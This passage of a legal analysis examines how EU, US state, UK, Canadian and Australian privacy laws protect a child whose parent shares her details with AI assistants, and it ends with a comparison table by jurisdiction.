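Eurochild sums up Article 8 as requiring verified parental consent for processing the data of children below that age, but the article applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground and offers an online service directly to a child. Maya's mother uses ChatGPT as an adult with her own account, so Article 8 doesn't apply, and it wouldn't matter if Maya were fifteen instead of nine. It could apply if Maya had her own profile in Kaleida, the family assistant that children can use.

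Article 8 of the GDPR therefore resembles COPPA, but a European child whom Article 8 doesn't cover still has all the regulation's other protections.

### Purpose, storage and notice

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation lets a company collect data only for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. The company specifies those purposes, not the parent. Maya's mother shared the football session so that Maya would arrive on time with her shin pads, but a company that listed model training in its privacy policy from the start can say that it never changed its purpose when it trains on the timetable.

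The principle is more useful against vague purposes and later changes. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. If the company behind a household app promised only to organise family life and then started training models on old calendars, it would normally have to show that the new use was compatible with the old one or get consent. Compatibility depends partly on how sensitive the data is and how the new use might affect Maya.

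Storage limitation means that a company may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. The GDPR sets no number of months, so the company chooses a period and must be able to justify it. Google's three years for a chat that a reviewer has read may be defensible as a way to check quality, but it is harder to see why the copy would need Maya's name for that long. (Ohai's promise to European users that it won't keep identifiable data for longer than necessary adds nothing to this rule.)

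A company that gets someone's data from another person must also tell the person it describes, usually within a month. It has to explain what data it holds, why, for how long and where the data came from. Read literally, this rule would require OpenAI to write to Maya, the coach and a dozen party guests.

In practice, the exceptions remove most of this duty. It doesn't apply to people who already have the information, and a company might argue that Maya has it if her mother has read the privacy policy. It also doesn't apply if telling people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, although the company must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information. This second exception makes sense for the party guests. OpenAI would first have to work out who they were, and an email telling a family that their son's name had come up in someone else's chat would alarm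 them and expose Maya's mother. But it also means the guests will almost certainly never learn that OpenAI has their data, even though they have a right to know.

### Erasure and objection

If a company relies on legitimate interests to use someone's data, that person can object for reasons relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. Maya's reason might be that her family is hiding from a violent relative, or that the chats discuss her speech disorder. If the company uses the data for direct marketing, the person can object without giving a reason, and the company must always stop.

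A successful objection normally also gives a right to erasure. The right also applies when the company no longer needs the data or never had a valid legal ground for using it. A company has one month to respond to a request, or three in complicated cases, and can refuse if, for example, it needs the data to defend a legal claim.

The GDPR gives people who signed up for an online service as children an additional ground for erasing data the service collected under Article 8. Maya can't use this ground because her mother signed up. She has to rely on the general grounds, which require more argument.

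Maya's mother hardly needs this right, because she can delete the chat herself. It matters to people who can't open the account, and they have to prove that the data is about them. The GDPR doesn't require a company to gather more information just to identify someone. If Maya's father asked OpenAI in writing to erase everything about her, OpenAI could reply that it doesn't know which Maya he means. He could provide the mother's email address, but a helpful answer would then reveal to him that she had discussed their daughter with ChatGPT.

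### When the family disagrees

The GDPR doesn't specify who exercises a young child's rights. National family law usually gives that role to whoever has parental responsibility, which separated parents often share.

Suppose Maya's parents have separated. Her mother relies on an AI assistant to get Maya to her appointments, but her father wants Maya's speech therapy kept out of any assistant. Family law may let the parent Maya lives with make everyday decisions alone but require both parents to agree on important ones. In 2021 a court in Düsseldorf held that both parents had to consent before pictures of their children appeared on social media. A private calendar exposes a child much less than a public photo, so a court might well treat connecting it to an assistant as an everyday matter. Letting a company train on the therapy entry is more like posting the photo, so it may require both parents'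 consent.

If a father objects to what the mother shares about their child, OpenAI is badly placed to settle the dispute. It can't easily check who has custody, and it would risk taking one parent's side without knowing the facts. The father could complain to a data protection authority, but a family court would probably be more useful because it can tell the mother directly what she may share.

Maya could also disagree with both of them. At fourteen, she might want an old chat about her speech deleted while her mother wants to keep it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires authorities to take a child's views into account according to age and maturity. The Irish Data Protection Commission said in 2021 guidance that children can exercise their own data rights once they are capable of it, if that is in their best interests, and it set no minimum age. So Maya could write to OpenAI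 herself. But the chat is also her mother's correspondence, and there is no simple rule for choosing between them. Maya would at least have a good case that the company should stop using the chat for training, which would still let her mother keep it.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first GDPR fine on generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground. It also objected to OpenAI's privacy policy, lack of age checks and failure to report a March 2023 data breach, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The Garante also ordered OpenAI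 to run a six-month publicity campaign in the Italian media.

The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which challenged the Garante's power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, but in February 2024, about nine months before the Garante decided the case, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its main EU base. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the case then.

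The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum had questioned the size of the fine but thought the findings were hard to contest.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because OpenAI's conduct at launch was over before the company had any connection with Ireland. If that is right, there may be no regulator left with the power to punish that conduct. The paper also says that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating, could make its pending cases collapse by setting up an EU office at the right moment.

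Their concern is mainly about the past. For chats today, the route for complaints is clearer, but it runs mostly through Ireland, because most US and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters there, according to the privacy campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026). An Italian mother can complain about OpenAI to Italy's regulator, the Garante, but the Irish regulator would normally lead the case.

The Garante can still act alone against companies without an EU base, which is presumably why it could fine the maker of Character.AI €158,000 in July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the Garante found an inadequate privacy notice, a late risk assessment, and weaknesses in age checks and the protection of minors.

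Both Italian cases concerned children as possible users, and the Dutch and German cases were disputes within families. None of them settled what an AI company owes a child whose parent typed in her details. Until a regulator or court addresses that question directly, a company's duties to Maya depend on how one reads the regulation.

### Erasing a child from a trained model

Deleting a chat doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it. Whether Maya can demand more than the chat's deletion depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

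Hamburg's data protection authority says a language model doesn't contain personal data, and Moerel and Storm note that Denmark's authority took a similar position in 2023. On this view, a child has rights over the chat in which a parent mentions her, and over an answer that mentions her, but none over the model. In December 2024, however, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator could in principle order the company to delete the training data or even the model.

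The EDPB's view fits better with the extraction experiments described earlier. For a single football session, though, the result is probably the same under either view, because retraining a large model without one sentence would be very expensive and regulators would be unlikely to order it for Maya alone. A company can block its chatbot from answering questions about a named person, which helps when the model does repeat something, but this hides the information without removing it. Maya is therefore much better protected if someone objects before training than if they request erasure afterwards.

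### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. The changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are still a proposal.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two will negotiate with the Commission. Parliament's camps were still far apart two weeks before the Council's agreement (Stroebele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

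The Council's text would add an Article 88bis, under which companies could use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. KIberblick points out that many companies already rely on this ground, but that it is legally contested. (A court in Cologne accepted it in May 2025 for Meta's plan to train on adults' public posts.)

The governments changed their minds quickly. In April they still opposed the clause, as Agence Europe (2026) reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Agence Europe also reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises on EU legislation, had supported the idea in February if it came with safeguards.

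The effect of Article 88bis on Maya depends on whether companies would still have to balance their interests against hers. Noyb, which is campaigning against the change, says they would not have to in any meaningful way, and that the law would assume an AI company's interests come first. It stresses that the clause would cover old chats and people who, like Maya, have never been an AI company's customers. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls the legal ground shaky but reports that it would remain Article 6, including the right to object. On his account, the extra weight that Article 6 gives to children should therefore survive.

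The right to object could end up weaker than first planned. The Commission's 2025 draft gave people an unconditional right to object to AI training. According to noyb, the Council's version only refers to the existing right, so families would have to give the company reasons based on their situation instead of simply opting out.

The Commission also wanted to relax Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets despite a company's efforts to keep it out. If the change remains after negotiations, a company that accidentally trained on Maya's therapy entry would face much less legal risk than it does now.

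The Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would no longer cover some data from which a company had removed direct identifiers. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected this change and kept the existing definition. Under the narrower definition, a company might have argued that a chat about a nine-year-old with speech therapy on Thursdays was no longer personal data once the company had removed the child's name and her mother's account details.

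The Omnibus would therefore mostly affect the table's training row. It wouldn't create a contract between a company and Maya or make her mother responsible for the chats.

### The EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the US bill of the same name. The proposal's stated aim is to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). Social media platforms couldn't offer accounts to children under 13, and children aged 13 or 14 could use the platforms only through limited "mini accounts" that a parent sets up (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

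The proposal would also require providers of AI companions, and of general chatbots that minors can use, to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent, according to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026).

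These duties apply when Maya herself uses a service, so they probably wouldn't change much about what her mother tells a service. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed their positions, and the proposal could change a good deal.

The proposal might affect family data indirectly, by making companies check more users' ages and making parents prove who they are. Meineck (2026), in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen*, summarises an opinion of 12 November in which the European Data Protection Supervisor said the planned age checks go too far. A parent who sets up a mini account would have to prove digitally that they have custody, and no system for this exists yet. If the EU builds one, a company could use it to check whether the man asking it to erase Maya's data is her father, but it still wouldn't know whether her mother agreed. According to Meineck, the supervisor also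 complained that the proposal assumes traditional families.

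## US state laws and the UK, Canadian and Australian children's codes

Outside the EU, Maya's protection often depends on how a law words its definitions. Some laws protect a child only when a company collects data from her, and others only when she uses the service. Neither kind covers Maya, because her mother types in the football sessions and Maya has never opened the app. Only laws that protect whoever the data is about apply to her.

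Many US states have their own privacy laws, which differ widely on this point. The UK, Canada and Australia each have a general privacy law that protects Maya's data. Each also has a code or draft code for children, which may or may not protect it.

### Data collected from a child

Virginia's general privacy law, the Consumer Data Protection Act, uses wording similar to COPPA's. Its extra rules for "sensitive data" cover "personal data collected from a known child". Since January 2025, companies have also generally needed a parent's consent to sell such data, use it for targeted advertising or keep it longer than the service reasonably requires. These rules would apply if Maya told Kaleida about her football club, but not if her mother typed the same thing.

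Sensitive data also includes anything that reveals a "mental or physical health diagnosis", no matter who supplied it, so a mention of speech therapy might qualify. But for a known child under 13, Virginia requires the company to comply with COPPA, which generally doesn't cover what a parent supplies. It is unclear whether the company then has any extra duty.

Virginia's ordinary privacy rights are broader than its rules for children. Residents can ask a company to delete data "provided by or obtained about" them, and a parent can make the request for a young child. Either of Maya's parents could ask the company to delete the record of her football session, even though Maya didn't supply it.

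### A child who uses the service

New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, protects people under 18 only if they are "covered users". This means they use a website, app or connected device, and either the company actually knows they are minors or the service is aimed primarily at minors. For users aged 13 to 17, the company can process data only if they consent or if this is strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as providing what they asked for. For younger users, it must follow COPPA. If Maya doesn't use ChatGPT herself, the Act gives her no rights over the details it holds about her, even if they cover a whole year.

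South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Design Code took effect on 1 March 2026. According to Fasken (2026), it covers online services "reasonably likely to be accessed by minors" that meet certain revenue or data-volume thresholds. California passed a similar law in 2022, but a federal judge blocked it in 2023 and again in 2025.

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, is the model for these state laws. Osler's *Insights into Canada’s development of children’s privacy framework* describes it as the first statutory code of its kind. The UK's data protection regulator wrote it under the Data Protection Act 2018, and it came into force in 2020. Its 15 standards include setting privacy to high and profiling to off by default. Breaking a standard isn't unlawful in itself, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant.

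The code applies to online services likely to be accessed by users under 18, as the law firm MLT Aikins notes. The regulator takes "likely" to mean more likely than not. A company can't avoid the code just by banning children in its terms if a significant number use the service anyway.

An app like HeyCarlton, which only adults may use, would probably fall outside the code if its ban on children works, since a nine-year-old has little reason to open an app for family admin. That could change if families started leaving the app open on a kitchen tablet. Kaleida has a mode for children, so the code would clearly cover it.

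An app outside the code still has to follow the UK GDPR, the UK's version of the EU regulation. The details of Maya's football session are still her personal data, and the company needs a legal ground to use them and a reason to keep them. But Maya loses the code's more concrete protections, such as having profiling off by default.

OpenAI accepts ChatGPT users from the age of 13, so the code presumably applies to the service. But the code lets a company work out which of its users are children and apply the standards only to them, and Maya's mother is an adult. The data minimisation standard limits companies to the data they need for the parts of a service "in which a child is actively and knowingly engaged". Maya isn't engaged in any part of ChatGPT, so a literal reading would stop OpenAI from holding anything about her. But the regulator was probably thinking only of children who use the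 service.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added part of the code's approach to the UK GDPR. Companies whose services children are likely to access must now consider how children can "best be protected and supported when using" those services, and that children have different needs at different ages. This duty has the same limit as the code.

Two of the Act's other changes could help Maya more. In its data protection work, the regulator must now take into account that children merit specific protection, whether or not they use a service. Since June 2026, companies have also had to give people a way to complain about the use of their data and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. A parent could complain on Maya's behalf without having an account.

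Canada's privacy commissioner published a children's code on 20 October 2026. It is guidance on how PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, applies to children. *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (Canadian Privacy Law Blog, 2026) stresses that the code creates no new legal duties and that the courts decide what PIPEDA requires. Some of the things the code says companies "must" do are already law, and others are the commissioner's interpretation. The commissioner can investigate a company and take it to court, but can't fine it for ignoring the guidance.

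Under the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children’s privacy code* (2026), companies must collect only what is "directly necessary for the service". They should get opt-in consent for non-essential uses, with a separate choice for each optional feature, and should not use children's information to profile them. For a child Maya's age, the commissioner expects a parent to consent and the company to give the child a simple written or visual explanation.

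If these expectations applied to Maya's data, an assistant could use the football session to answer a question about shin pads, but the company should ask before using it to train a model. The expectation about profiles is harder to apply to a family organiser. Parents want Fambot to keep a profile of each child, and the commissioner is presumably more worried about profiles that predict what a child will do or buy.

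The code lists signs that a service is "directed at children" separately from signs that it is "likely to be accessed by children", so an adults-only app raises much the same doubt as in the UK. Its summary applies the retention limit to information "collected from children", which doesn't clearly include what a parent types. PIPEDA fills part of this gap because it protects information about any identifiable person and already forbids companies from keeping it longer than they need it.

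Respondents to the commissioner's consultation mostly wanted a broad code, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that they too described its scope in terms of services children use or are likely to access. The Canadian Bar Association's *Enabling the exercise of children’s privacy rights* argues for going further and protecting children who "are not the users but are the subject of the information". Its example is a daycare's app for communicating with parents, which may hold a lot of information about a child who never opens it.

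### Any child the data is about

Australia's regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), has proposed a code that would cover services like the daycare app. It published a draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 5 June. At the start of December, OAIC's *Children’s Online Privacy Code* still listed the final version as due by 10 December. The rules below therefore come from the draft, and the final code may differ. It may also take effect some time after it is registered, according to Mallesons' *OAIC consults on new Children’s Online Privacy Code* (2026).

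OAIC's draft *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026) applies to services that children are likely to access and to services "primarily concerned with the activities of children". Its examples include family photo-sharing apps, school management systems and internet-connected baby monitors. OAIC's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) explains that such a service may pose comparable privacy risks even if no child accesses it.

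The examples don't include a family organiser. Fambot, which looks for family emails and turns them into dates and tasks, seems close to a school management system. But the word "primarily" will probably cause arguments, because a company could say that its app also handles the parents' dinners and dentist appointments.

ChatGPT is probably covered as a service that children are likely to access, because teenagers use it, even though it isn't primarily about children's activities. Most of the draft's limits on covered services apply to "personal information about a child", whether or not the child is the user. Read literally, these limits would protect Maya in her mother's chats. However, the draft gives control over optional data uses to "an end-user" who is a child, and the explanatory statement refers to what "the child has signed up for". OAIC may not have thought much about children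 who appear only in an adult's account.

If the limits do apply, they are stricter than anything in the UK or Canadian codes. By default, a company could collect and use only what is strictly necessary to provide the service. Using the football session to answer Maya's mother when she asks what Maya needs on Tuesday would pass that test. Training a model on the session, or using it to choose the ads that pay for a free plan, would presumably fail, because the explanatory statement excludes marketing, service improvement and indirect funding of the service.

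A company would generally need consent to use a child's data for a different purpose, and the use would also have to be in the child's best interests. Australian law normally lets companies use personal data for a related purpose that the person would reasonably expect, but the draft drops that exception for children. So even if Maya's mother agreed to let a company train on the speech therapy entry, the company would still have to explain how this was good for Maya, which would be difficult.

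A parent must consent for a child under 15, and the company must take reasonable steps to confirm that the person consenting has parental responsibility. It can't bundle several uses into one request, or refuse access to the service because a parent rejects a use that isn't strictly necessary. Gemini's current "Keep activity" setting ties calendar access to model training, which would be hard to reconcile with these rules. Consent would also expire after 12 months at most, and each time the company asked for it, it would have to send the child a notice they could understand.

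Under the draft code, Maya or a parent could also ask the company to destroy information about her (DLA Piper, *Australia exposure draft of Children’s Online Privacy Code signals tougher standards*, 2026). The draft works less well for the dozen children on her party guest list. A company that wanted to train on the list would need consent from each guest's parents, and it has no practical way to contact them. In practice it would have to leave children's details out of training, which may be what the OAIC wants.

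Canada may also extend its law. On 15 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. The law firm WeirFoulds reports that the bill lists "a child's personal information" as sensitive and treats inferred data as personal information. Neither rule depends on who supplied the data. If an assistant inferred from the calendar that Maya has a speech disorder, the bill would protect that inference too. In the US, the FTC has refused to extend COPPA to inferences drawn from a parent's data.

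The Government of Canada (2026) says the bill would let people request deletion in certain circumstances and give a new regulator power to issue binding orders. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the worst offences. The bill was at second reading in the House of Commons in late August and had not been debated, according to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026).

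California's Consumer Privacy Act protects "consumers", which it defines as California residents. Maya would count if she lived there, even though she has never bought or used anything from OpenAI. A parent can ask on her behalf what personal information a company has collected about her, including what her mother typed.

Her right to deletion is narrower. It covers only information about her that the company "collected from the consumer", and the details of the football session came from her mother. This limit matters most to Maya's father and the parents of the party guests. They can ask what information a company holds about their children, but this Act gives them no clear right to make the company delete what someone else typed.

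California also bars companies from selling the data of a child they know is under 16, or sharing it for advertising based on activity across different companies' services, unless the child authorises it or, for a child under 13, a parent does. The child doesn't have to be the person typing, so "Maya is nine" in her mother's chat could be enough to trigger this rule, though it wouldn't be enough under COPPA. Since January 2026, the state's regulations have also treated personal information about a child known to be under 16 as sensitive, which lets a parent limit some uses of it.

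The rule on sales doesn't stop a company from training its own model on Maya's timetable, because the company isn't selling the data. It also doesn't stop OpenAI from showing her mother an ad for dinosaur balloons based on a ChatGPT conversation. A more general California rule requires uses like these to be reasonably necessary for, and proportionate to, a purpose that the company has disclosed and that fits the context.

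Maryland's wording is broader than Virginia's. Its Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' use of data since April 2026, treats as sensitive any personal data about a consumer whom the company "knows or has reason to know is a child", meaning under 13. This covers everything a company knowingly holds about Maya, whoever typed it.

A company in Maryland can collect or use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary for a product or service "requested by the consumer to whom the personal data pertains". Taken literally, this would stop the company from reminding Maya's mother about shin pads, because the football session pertains to Maya and her mother made the request. A court would probably treat the mother as asking on Maya's behalf, since the Act lets parents exercise a child's rights. Training a model on the session isn't strictly necessary for a reminder on either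 reading. The company also can't sell the data, even with a parent's consent.

Maryland's law therefore gives Maya the most protection of the state laws compared here. It is new, and the courts have not yet shown how narrowly they will interpret "strictly necessary".

### Small companies and enforcement

Size thresholds exempt many small companies from the state laws. California's law applies to a business with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. It also applies to a business that buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or makes at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. A start-up whose family-organising app is funded by subscriptions could stay below all three thresholds for years.

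Virginia's usual threshold is 100,000 residents whose data the company handles in a year, and Maryland's is 35,000. Both are lower for companies that earn a large part of their revenue from selling data. The counts include everyone the data is about, so if each household's records named 20 different residents of the state, including coaches, grandparents and party guests, an app would reach the threshold with 1,750 households in Maryland or 5,000 in Virginia. New York's Act has no such threshold, but it doesn't protect Maya.

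Australia's Privacy Act generally exempts businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, and the new code will bind only companies that the Act covers. A small Australian start-up could therefore build an app entirely about children's activities and fall outside the code. The UK GDPR and PIPEDA have no general exemption for small businesses.

Families mostly can't enforce the state laws. The attorney general brings cases in New York, Virginia and Maryland, and California also has a dedicated privacy agency. Individual Californians can sue over certain data breaches, but not because a company kept a child's timetable too long. In Australia, a breach of the code would count as an interference with privacy. *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy Code* (Read, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalty at up to A$3.3 million, with higher amounts for serious cases.

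### Comparison by jurisdiction

The table shows how each jurisdiction treats details about Maya that her mother gives to an assistant. The Australian row describes the March 2026 draft.

| | Is data from a parent covered? | Age limit | Retention | Secondary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | By the ordinary rights, but not the main rules for children | Under 13 for the children's rules | No fixed limit; a parent can request deletion | Must be compatible with the disclosed purpose, unless there is consent |
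| New York | No | Under 18 | No protection for Maya | No protection for Maya |
| California | Yes, except by the right to deletion | Under 16 for the rule on sales; none for other rights | No longer than reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose | Must fit a disclosed purpose; opt-in for sale or sharing for ads |
| Maryland | Yes | Under 13 for sensitive data | Only while strictly necessary for the requested service | Only if strictly necessary; no sale |
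| UK | By the UK GDPR; doubtful under the Children's Code | None for the UK GDPR; under 18 for the code | No longer than the purpose requires | Needs a legal ground and generally a compatible purpose |
| Canada | By PIPEDA; doubtful under the children's code | None for PIPEDA; under 18 for the code | No longer than necessary | Generally needs consent; the code expects an opt-in |
| Australia (draft) | Probably, if the code covers the service | Under 18; a parent consents for under-15s | Destruction on request; consent lasts 12 months at most | Generally needs consent and must be in the child's best interests |
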